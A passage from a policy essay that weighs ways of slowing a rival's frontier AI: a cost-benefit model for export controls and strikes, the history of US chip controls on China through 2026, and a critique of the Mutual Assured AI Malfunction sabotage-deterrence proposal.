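Suppose export controls would cut the rival's chance of arriving first from 0.3 to 0.2, with a loss of 1 in sales and goodwill. The gain is 0.1 × d × 100, or 10d, so the controls are worthwhile if d exceeds 0.1. Now suppose a military strike would cut the rival's chance from 0.3 to 0.1, but with a 5 percent risk of a war that would bring a loss of 200. The gain is 20d and the expected loss is 10, so the strike is worthwhile only if d exceeds 0.5.

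| Chance that arriving first is decisive (d) | Net gain from controls | Net gain from the strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −9 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −8 |
| 0.3 | 2 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |

A government that sees only a one-in-five chance that the decisive view is correct can reasonably restrict chip sales, but to justify the strike it would have to think the view more likely correct than not.

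Even that overstates the case for the strike, because it compares the strike with doing nothing. A government that could use controls instead should choose the strike only if d exceeds 0.9, the value at which the two options have equal net gains. If it had already imposed controls and the strike would still bring the rival's chance down to 0.1, the strike would add a gain of at most 10 for an expected cost of 10, so it would never be worth doing.

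The result for the strike also depends heavily on the assumed 5 percent risk of war. If the risk were 1 percent, the strike would be worthwhile from d = 0.1, the same threshold as for the controls. If it were 10 percent, the strike would not be worthwhile even if arriving first were certain to be decisive. Leaders could easily be wrong by this much about how a nuclear power would respond to an attack. With the risk at 5 percent, a government that thought being dominated was as bad as the war, and so set the loss at 200, would strike once d exceeded 0.25.

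### Postponement, retaliation and the country behind

The test assumes that slowing the rival makes it less likely to arrive first. Sometimes slowing it will only delay its arrival. Suppose its chance of arriving first stays at 0.3, but its arrival moves from five years away to seven. If the government discounts the future at 5 percent a year, the gain is only about 2.2d. The controls would then be worthwhile if d exceeded about 0.46, and the strike would never be worthwhile.

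A government gains more from the delay if it uses the extra time. If it spent the two years securing its military networks and making its nuclear forces harder to find, and this halved the chance that the rival's arrival would be decisive, the gain would be about 12.8d, again discounting at 5 percent a year. The controls would be worthwhile once d exceeded roughly 0.08, and the strike once it exceeded 0.78. If the government doesn't use the time in some such way, it will face the same decision again two years later. If it struck every two years, with a 5 percent risk of war each time, five strikes would bring the total risk of war to about 23 percent.

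A rival may also retaliate in kind. Suppose it answers the controls by withholding minerals that the other country's chip industry needs, which brings its own chance of arriving first back up to 0.25 and does further damage worth 1. The controls are then worthwhile only if d exceeds 0.4. If the rival answered the strike by hitting data centres, and so recovered half of its lost chance of arriving first, the strike would never be worthwhile.

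The leader has more to lose if rivals attack each other's data centres. Mueller suggests that a state losing the race might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". A threat to retaliate in kind may therefore not deter a country whose data centres are less valuable. Having more to lose also gives the leader a reason not to make sabotage an accepted practice.

The trailing country has more to gain from an attack. If the leader has a 0.7 chance of arriving first, and an attack with the same 5 percent risk of war would cut this to 0.4, the attack is worthwhile once d exceeds one-third. A leader whose rival has only a 0.05 chance of arriving first could gain at most 5 from attacking, which is half the expected cost.

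Mueller compares the danger to Japan's position in 1941, when leaders who thought the status quo was intolerable began a disastrous war. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might plausibly feel the same way. But they would usually have less drastic options, such as theft and copying. If China could steal the leading model or copy it within a few months, the American lead would be less likely to prove decisive, and d would fall. The follower faces its hardest choice if it thinks the leader is about to pull away and it can no longer steal or copy enough to keep up.

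### The conditions for delay

Slowing a rival is worth the cost when these conditions hold together:

1. The rival's power would grow so much, and so quickly, that it could not compensate other states along the way.
2. No inspections, shared technology or remaining threat of retaliation would hold the rival to its promises after it had won.
3. The chance that arriving first is decisive is above the threshold for the measure in question. That threshold may be low for export controls, but for an attack on a nuclear power it is high and may be impossible to reach.
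4. The measure makes the rival less likely to arrive first, or it buys time that the government has a definite plan to use.
5. The measure is still worthwhile after the rival has retaliated.
6. No cheaper measure would achieve most of the same result.
7. The government trusts its own side's AI much more than its rival's. Slowing the rival does nothing about the danger that a country will lose control of its own system.

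A government can be fairly sure of the sixth condition, because it can compare the measures open to it. The third is the hardest to judge, since nobody has ever had the capability in question.

### Why belief matters as much as fact

Leaders have to act on their own estimate of d. If they put it at 0.7 when the true figure is 0.1, they would expect a net gain of 4 from the strike but face an expected loss of 8. The same mistake about the controls would produce no expected loss, because the controls break even at 0.1. Underestimating d can also be harmful. If the true figure were 0.9, a government that dismissed the idea and did nothing would forgo an expected net gain of 8.

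Informed people disagree enough about what a state could gain from AGI to favor opposite policies. Fearon, in his later essay for Kreps and colleagues, argues that nuclear weapons would limit those gains, so there is "less reason to take costly or extreme policy measures" out of fear that China will get AGI first. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive. Evidence about present models cannot settle this disagreement, which is about what a much more capable system could do to a well-defended nuclear power.

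Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that a state cannot count AI capability as it counts missiles, so two governments may reach quite different conclusions about who is ahead. They add that most policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to treat it as science fiction. As long as leaders think this way, they in effect put d close to zero and have little motive for a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues think this would be most likely to change if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A government might then go from indifference to alarm within weeks, with little time to check whether the alarm was justified.

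Public statements can also raise a rival's estimate. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg's call for measures that "slow geopolitical rivals". Such remarks may be meant for voters or investors, but Chinese officials can read them as evidence of what the United States would do with a lead. Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that the American government has little influence here compared with companies, which have every incentive to exaggerate to attract investment.

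More accurate information can make conflict more likely. Powell points out that Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 after becoming more certain of Hitler's aims, because it concluded that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him. Similarly, good intelligence about a rival's laboratories could prevent an attack if it showed that the rival was years from a breakthrough, or provoke one if it showed that the breakthrough was close.

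## Slowing a rival by withholding chips and technology

Export controls need less evidence to justify them than any other way of slowing a rival, and they are the only one that a great power has openly used against another's frontier AI. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips that train and run the best models, and supporters of denial want it to go further. How much the United States has been willing to give up for these controls also helps to show whether delay is already a core aim.

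### Why chips are the point of leverage

A country needs researchers, data, electricity and chips to build frontier AI, and China is short only of chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, says Chinese companies have world-class talent, cheap energy and plenty of data. The United States cannot take these away, and research ideas spread whenever people publish or change jobs.

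Only a few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. China cannot buy these machines, and it cannot yet produce enough of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips also need. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of Finland's central bank, notes that Japan and the Netherlands have tightened their own rules on chipmaking equipment. Even a determined buyer therefore has few other suppliers.

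Chips are also easier to track than know-how. A government can count them, set a legal limit on their performance and inspect the buildings that hold them. Analysts usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, and the chips together draw as much electricity as a town.

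A company that is short of chips has to choose between training its next model and serving its current users. Anthropic argues that a lead in compute also compounds, since a company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms.

### American policy from 2022 to the end of 2026

In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, announced a change in the aim of American export policy. The United States had followed what he called a "sliding scale", trying only to stay a couple of generations ahead. He said it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. Anything that slowed China was therefore a gain, whereas the old policy had let China advance as long as the United States advanced too.

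Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The official purpose, to hinder China's military modernisation, was narrower than Sullivan's. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that stayed just within the limits. A year later BIS changed how it measured chip performance and extended its licensing rules to 43 countries to stop resale, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. The 2023 rules also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

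On 13 January 2025, in Biden's last full week in office, BIS published the broadest extension of the controls, the "AI diffusion rule", which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule exempted 18 allies and partners and set caps for many other countries. It also covered the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. President Donald Trump's administration dropped the rule that May, before it had a replacement.

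The United States reversed its policy on Nvidia's weaker chips twice in a year. Chinese customers had bought almost $18 billion worth of the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export limits. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and let them resume three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). The Chinese government then restricted imports of the H20.

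In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200. On 15 January BIS published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) under which it would review licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The rule capped shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff.

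Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes a move to managed access. Officials hoped that selling China older American chips, while withholding the newest, would weaken its drive for self-sufficiency. This was close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected.

By 11 May 2026 BIS had licensed the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional report covered in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Few arrived at first, and in July the US government described H200 exports to China as minimal. Deliveries then picked up. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but on 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments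 to China* (2026) says about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

Chinese companies had meanwhile begun renting chips they were not allowed to buy. Data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries bought Nvidia's best hardware and sold time on it to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to close this loophole, but the bill had not passed the Senate when Anthropic wrote in May.

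BIS closed it by regulation on 16 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, converted from the regulators' units given in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed abroad and requires licences for certain shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

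BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this as a sign of a split within the government. Chance also played a part in the timing, because Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known opponent of strict controls, had just stepped down in a scandal over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible chip smuggling. He returned within two weeks, but the rule remained in place. Nvidia then told customers in four of the Southeast Asian countries that it would not ship them advanced chips. Infostart's *Jensen Huang bőrdzsekije újra fénylik, de az Nvidia mozgástere egyre szűkül* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says it was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

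### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published its case for withholding chips and technology from China on 14 May 2026, six months before the rule on rented chips. It describes two versions of 2028, the year by which it expects AI that can transform economies. In the first, Washington has closed the loopholes, American models lead by 12 to 24 months, and the gap is growing. When an American company releases a big advance, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The United States uses the time to repair its software and set international rules, and it negotiates with China on safety from a position of strength.

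In the second scenario, Washington has done nothing or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster than the United States does, and its military hackers get further into American infrastructure. Chinese companies also sell cheap, adequate AI across much of the developing world.

The paper does not say that whoever arrives first wins permanently, and Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. Its worries include automated repression, pressure on companies to skip safety work, and armed forces that could field a new AI capability within weeks. A reader who doubts that AI will produce a wonder weapon could still accept much of this, because slowing a rival would prevent other losses too. The safety argument is weaker than the rest, since a country two years behind also has a reason to cut corners on safety.

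Both scenarios assume that American policy decides the outcome. Anthropic does not describe a 2028 in which the United States tightens its controls and China catches up anyway, or one in which it relaxes them and stays well ahead. Controls would matter little in either case, so a government deciding how much to sacrifice for them would want to know how likely these cases are.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. Its models compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and tighter controls would leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips. This is a reason to check its factual claims against other sources, though it does not make them wrong.

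Its other main request concerns distillation. Anthropic says Chinese companies have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers in bulk. It wants Congress to state clearly that this is illegal and make it easier for American companies to share information about the culprits. The White House has published a memo on the problem, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill.

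A ban on distillation has to be narrow, because the technique also has ordinary uses. CNAS (2026) distinguishes the unauthorised extraction of a model's abilities for a foreign adversary from legitimate uses, such as a company making a smaller version of its own model. Such a ban is harder to enforce than chip controls, because a company that sells its model's answers has to reveal them to customers, and a customer secretly using them to copy the model looks much like a legitimate one.

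The Commerce Department has also started to restrict access to models. In a letter that the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) analysed in June, the department treats remote use of an AI model as subject to export controls. The firm objects that the department has taken the opposite view of cloud software in its published opinions since 2009.

Chip controls may also help against distillation, since a company still needs a lot of compute to train on the answers it collects. Anthropic does not estimate how much of China's progress comes from distillation, so the value of stopping it is uncertain.

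### What the controls did to Chinese compute

Analysts can estimate how many chips China has and where they came from, but nobody can observe how many it would have had without the controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about an eighth, including what it rents abroad.

Chinese factories are far from making enough chips to replace those being withheld. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another think tank. It puts Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of at most 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, compared with 6.9 million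 for all American production.

Smuggling is much harder to measure. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), analysts estimated it in two ways:

- They added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. They discounted this for allegations that may be false, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The result was about 530,000.
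- They multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each was likely to sell in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave about 700,000.

Epoch's central estimate from combining the two is 660,000, about a third of all China's AI compute at the time. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025) had estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips, or 10 percent of the compute China acquired that year for training.

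The Institute for Progress later estimated that 24 percent of China's current AI compute comes from renting abroad and 22 percent from smuggling, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. If that is right, Chinese companies get nearly half of their AI compute in ways that undermine the purpose of the controls.

Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of what China might have bought legally. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* lists China's share of the company's revenue by year. The last column shows what sales to China would have been if it had kept its 2021 share.

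| Year | Sales to China | China's share | Sales at a 26 percent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $7.1 billion | 26% | $7.1 billion |
| 2022 | $5.8 billion | 21.5% | $7.0 billion |
| 2023 | $10.3 billion | 17% | $16 billion |
| 2024 | $17.1 billion | 13% | $34 billion |
| 2025 (nine months) | $11.3 billion | 7.6% | $39 billion |

On this assumption, China bought about half as much as it otherwise would have in 2024 and less than a third in 2025. The figures include chips for video games and leave out chips smuggled into China. China's share might also have fallen without the controls, as American companies spent more. Even so, the shortfall is large enough to suggest that the controls deprived China of a great deal of compute.

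The effect of chip controls on Chinese models is less clear. Researchers estimate that the best American models are about six months ahead, but nobody has measured how much of that gap is due to chips rather than money, data or experience. The strongest evidence comes from the affected companies. Anthropic quotes Chinese executives who say a shortage of compute is their main constraint. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

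If stricter enforcement cut off everything Chinese companies rent and smuggle, they would have a little over half their present compute. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fourfold a year in recent years, so by a crude calculation this loss would set them back about five months. Added to the present gap of six months, that comes close to the bottom of Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. This estimate is generous, because smuggled chips already in China will stay there. To reach the top of the range, the controls would have to keep widening the gap as new chips appeared.

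### Objections and replies

Nvidia has long complained about lost sales. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cut the company's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*. Nvidia's Colette Kress replied that other customers wanted the chips and that total revenue would not suffer. While chips are scarce, most of those that China can't buy go to other customers, often American companies. Nvidia would start to lose revenue if supply caught up with demand.

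Smuggling is a better objection, because it shows how little the United States has spent on enforcement. Mint reports that eight American export-control officers covered the whole world last year, with one in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that when an officer visited a warehouse there in December 2025 to check on a company's servers, staff showed him dummies with stickers peeled from the real machines. Congress has since paid for more officers, and there should be 20 by the end of 2026. Even with smuggling, the controls slow a rival somewhat, since smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the normal price.

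Paul Triolo, an analyst of China's technology industry, calls the whole policy a "costly illusion of control". He argues that the controls have hurt American companies and cooperation on AI safety, and have pushed China to build its own chip industry without keeping it from advanced AI. On this view, the controls delay China briefly but make it a stronger and less dependent rival.

Anthropic correctly replies that China was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls, but Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy from Huawei while they could get Nvidia's products. The controls gave Huawei a captive market. A better reply is that Huawei's output is falling further behind Nvidia's. Triolo's argument may still prove right over ten or fifteen years, but whether that matters depends on when the most dangerous period comes. A stronger Chinese chip industry in 2038 is acceptable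 if AI could be decisive by 2030, but the tradeoff looks poor if AI spreads slowly and no single date matters much.

Restricting chips may also be the wrong way to slow some kinds of AI. *Two Loops*, a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, points out that openly available models have reduced the compute needed to use AI. Chinese factories that use these models produce data that improves the next generation of industrial AI. The paper concludes that China may have an advantage in manufacturing even if limits on training succeed.

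Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, says most Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, adoption and robots than about reaching AGI. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre credit the controls with part of the American lead and want them strictly enforced, but they count four other contests in which the United States' position is less secure.

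### Beijing's own levers

China can withhold materials too. In December 2024, after Biden expanded the chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors, satellites and weapons. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite. China added seven rare earth elements to its export controls in April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, and broadened the restrictions that October.

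The pressure worked. In September 2025, BIS had extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it, closing an easy way around the restrictions. After Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping reached a trade truce in late October, BIS suspended the rule in November for a year, as Swanson reports in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025), and China paused its mineral ban and its latest rare-earth controls.

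China has extended its pause of the ban on critical mineral exports to 27 January 2027. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that exporters still need licences and that the ban on sales to the American military remains in force. China has also threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule.

China has used these controls mainly to bargain, not to slow American AI. A shortage of gallium or rare earths would hurt carmakers and weapons manufacturers at least as much as AI companies. But the threat of a shortage makes it riskier for the United States to deny China chips. That threat is strongest now, before the United States has developed other sources. American chip controls can also lose their force over time, because using them gives China a reason to find substitutes.

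### How high delay really ranks

The H200 licences would be hard to explain if slowing China were one of Washington's first aims. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the chips that BIS had licensed by May 2026 had more computing capacity than Epoch's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If all the licensed chips had been delivered, they would have raised China's total computing capacity at the end of 2025 by more than 40 percent. They stayed out of China mainly because Beijing blocked them.

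A 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of chip sales would raise at most about $600 million, which the federal government spends in under an hour. No government that thought a decisive advantage was at stake would give up part of it for so little. More plausibly, officials thought selling older chips would do little harm or would keep China dependent, and they wanted good relations with Beijing and Nvidia.

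The suspension of the blacklist rule is weaker evidence, because the United States got something valuable in return. A government that cares a great deal about delaying a rival might still give up one control to keep its factories supplied with rare earths.

The United States has also kept its most important controls through every reversal, refusing to sell China Nvidia's newest chips or to let ASML supply its best machines. It issued the rule on rented chips days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, when a government that cared only about the truce would have waited. But Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump had put off tougher limits, explaining that "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". He also suggested that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

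Slowing China is therefore a lasting aim of American policy, but not one of its highest. Washington will accept lost sales and diplomatic friction to keep the best chips from China, but it has traded away lesser controls when Beijing threatened something the United States needed. A government would behave roughly this way if it thought frontier AI might be decisive but doubted it. It would also do so if some officials were convinced and others were not, and the record of the November rule supports this second explanation.

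China turned away hundreds of thousands of H200s, partly to protect its own chipmakers and reportedly also for fear of hidden vulnerabilities. This too suggests that Beijing does not expect the next few years of AI research to settle the balance of power, since a government that did would surely take every chip it could get. Refusing the H200s was easier while Chinese companies were renting better chips in Malaysia, so the new rule may lead Beijing to reconsider.

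The US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the pause on China's mineral ban ends on 27 January. Data centres that already rent restricted chips to Chinese companies have until February to get a licence or drop those customers. If Washington weakens the licensing rule to save the truce, it will again have put trade ahead of slowing China.

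## Slowing a rival by threatening sabotage

Export controls work slowly and do nothing about the chips a rival already owns. A government that feared a rival's breakthrough within months would need a faster way to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that such a government would threaten sabotage, and that the threat could help keep the peace. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War stalemate in which each superpower could still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

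The argument for threatening sabotage begins with the claim that a state racing for superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. It may be able to dominate them if it keeps control, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger, including its allies. A government could therefore want to stop a rival's project even if it doubted that AI would ever produce a wonder weapon.

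### From espionage to strikes

The mildest step is espionage, which tells a government what its rival is doing and where, but damages nothing. The next is covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run, the long computation that produces a model. More severe steps are open cyberattacks on data centres, and then physical attacks on the buildings or their power supply. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds killing leading researchers and, as the most extreme step, nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere that would ruin electronics across a continent. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before it.

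Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to do several things to keep a small act of sabotage from growing into a war:

- tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage, and how the response would grow if the project continued
- build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people
- avoid burying or fortifying data centres in ways that a rival would read as preparation for a bid for dominance
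- develop ways to check on each other, such as confirming where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres.

The leader would have to stay vulnerable on purpose. Delaney points out that a supporter of MAIM might even oppose the highest standard of computer security for AI companies, since a rival that could neither see into a project nor hack it would be more likely to use missiles. But poor security also lets the rival steal the model. A defender of the proposal, commenting on an article by two of its critics, calls theft itself a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap. Theft does narrow the gap, but it also gives a second government a dangerous system, so it doesn't help anyone whose main fear is loss of control.

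### A prediction and a recommendation

In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt write that states "may soon enter" this form of deterrence and predict that it will become the default. They also recommend that governments strengthen it, because they think it can be stable. Their prediction could be right and their recommendation still wrong, if states do sabotage each other's projects and this leads to war.

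Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has tried to estimate how likely the prediction is. He assumes that the United States is ahead and breaks the prediction into three steps:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
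3. If it does, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. But by his definitions the delay has already happened at the second step, so his figures imply a 42 percent chance of it. They also imply a 17 percent chance that China successfully sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome most likely to end in a major war. These are one researcher's guesses, but if they are right, sabotage would slow a rival more often than it would produce a settlement.

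The first step is uncertain because spies can report what American companies are building, but cannot tell Beijing what it will lead to. Delaney adds that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will ever reach superintelligence. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered this and other criticisms in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands do not need to be convinced, because preparing to spy on and disrupt a rival's technology is already their job. That explains why the means of sabotage would exist, but a political leader would still have to believe in the danger before ordering anything that risked a war.

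### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to prevent Iran from building a nuclear weapon.

Hendrycks and Khoja use this difference to dismiss several of Wildeford and Delaney's points. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven features that make MAD work and finds that MAIM lacks or may lack all of them. For instance, the victim of a nuclear attack knows who attacked it, and enough of its weapons survive for it to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither condition, because sabotage ruins a training run whether or not anyone finds out who did it, and the saboteur is not retaliating for anything.

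The answer is right about denial, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, minor sabotage to warn the rival that it has crossed a line. Anonymous sabotage is a poor warning because the victim may think it was an accident or blame the wrong country. For the lower steps of the ladder to work as warnings, the victim has to know who is responsible and what they object to.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that a more serious difference is that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM makes a standing threat to strike first official policy. A government with a secure second strike can wait when its radar shows something odd, because it will still be able to retaliate an hour later, but under MAIM a government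 that waits may lose its only chance to act.

### Where the threshold lies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, had already criticised the proposal in March 2025. Their paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia and has no obvious threshold for attacking. Wildeford and Delaney add that the leader could advance in steps, each too small to justify a response.

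Hendrycks and Khoja propose an "intelligence recursion" as the threshold for disrupting a rival's AI development. They define it as fully autonomous AI research and development, unlike today's research, in which AI assists people. They think disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival had a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help.

If the line is set at "fully" automated research, a company that kept people in charge of the last tenth of the work would never cross it. That company could still work up to ten times faster, the speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues themselves consider dangerous. Lowering the line to 90 or 70 percent would help only if outsiders could measure how much of a foreign company's research AI was doing.

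They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how devastating the attack would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft and drones near NATO territory. There is no published rule for when an ally will shoot one down, but the possibility probably makes Russia more cautious.

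This shows that vague threats can deter. But crashing a power grid is a single act that the victim notices at once and the attacker knows is hostile, whereas adding chips to a data centre, or giving an AI system slightly more of the research to do, is ordinary business. The objection that MAIM has no threshold at all is therefore wrong, but gradual advances remain a concern.

### Seeing a rival's progress

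Even if governments agreed on a threshold, they would still need to know when a rival had crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways they could get this wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. Or it might miss a new model design that put China far ahead without any unusual purchases.

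Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but Arnold doubts they are a good guide to progress. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek spent much less on it than American companies were spending on their best models, partly because of better algorithms, and its quality surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. R1 only brought DeepSeek closer to the leaders, but a government that can miss a rival catching up could perhaps also miss one pulling ahead.

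False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival is making a real bid for dominance. If analysts detect a real bid nine times in ten, and raise a false alarm one time in ten when there is none, about two out of three alarms would be false. A false alarm that leads to more spying does little harm, but one that leads to an airstrike could start a war.

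Watching a rival more closely has drawbacks. A spy who can tell how far a project has got can usually steal from it too, so the rival has good reason to treat all spying as theft. A country close to a breakthrough would also want to appear further behind than it was, and Arnold expects advanced AI to make such deception more convincing. Even without deception, assessing progress in the United States would take a great deal of effort, because at least a dozen companies there work on frontier models.

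Hendrycks and Khoja reply that all this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would be suspicious of each other anyway, but a policy of sabotage gives them plans and prepared attacks to act on, which makes a mistaken suspicion more dangerous. The proposed remedy is verification. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that states will not rush to adopt it without a strong reason, but they think the threat of sabotage will provide one. The threat would therefore have to come before verification, in the years when governments could see least of what their rivals were doing, which is when the objection is strongest.

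### Progress that outruns detection

The idea of destroying a data centre to stop dangerous AI is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis points out that such threats assume there is a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time to prevent AI smarter than humans. He doubts that MAIM's proponents have found it. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, so a rival that detected its start would have no time to respond.

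They answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Delaney expects a similar range. He notes that very fast progress would take China by surprise, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead, so sabotage has a purpose only in between. The range matters because a government has to collect the evidence, convince its leaders and prepare an attack, which might be possible in six months but almost certainly not in two weeks.

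If the recursion turns out to be too fast, Hendrycks and Khoja would set the threshold earlier. This would give governments more time to act but less justification for doing so. A limit on the size of training runs, for example, would be easier to check than the degree of automation, but it would also cover many projects that threatened nobody. Their reply adequately answers Abecassis's objection if progress takes many months, but if it takes weeks, the objection stands until states have agreed on an earlier threshold and can verify it.

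### What the threat costs the target

Abecassis and the RAND critics also doubt that sabotage would hurt enough to deter. A country that ignores the threat and suffers an attack loses only the project it would have given up by complying, so it might as well continue.

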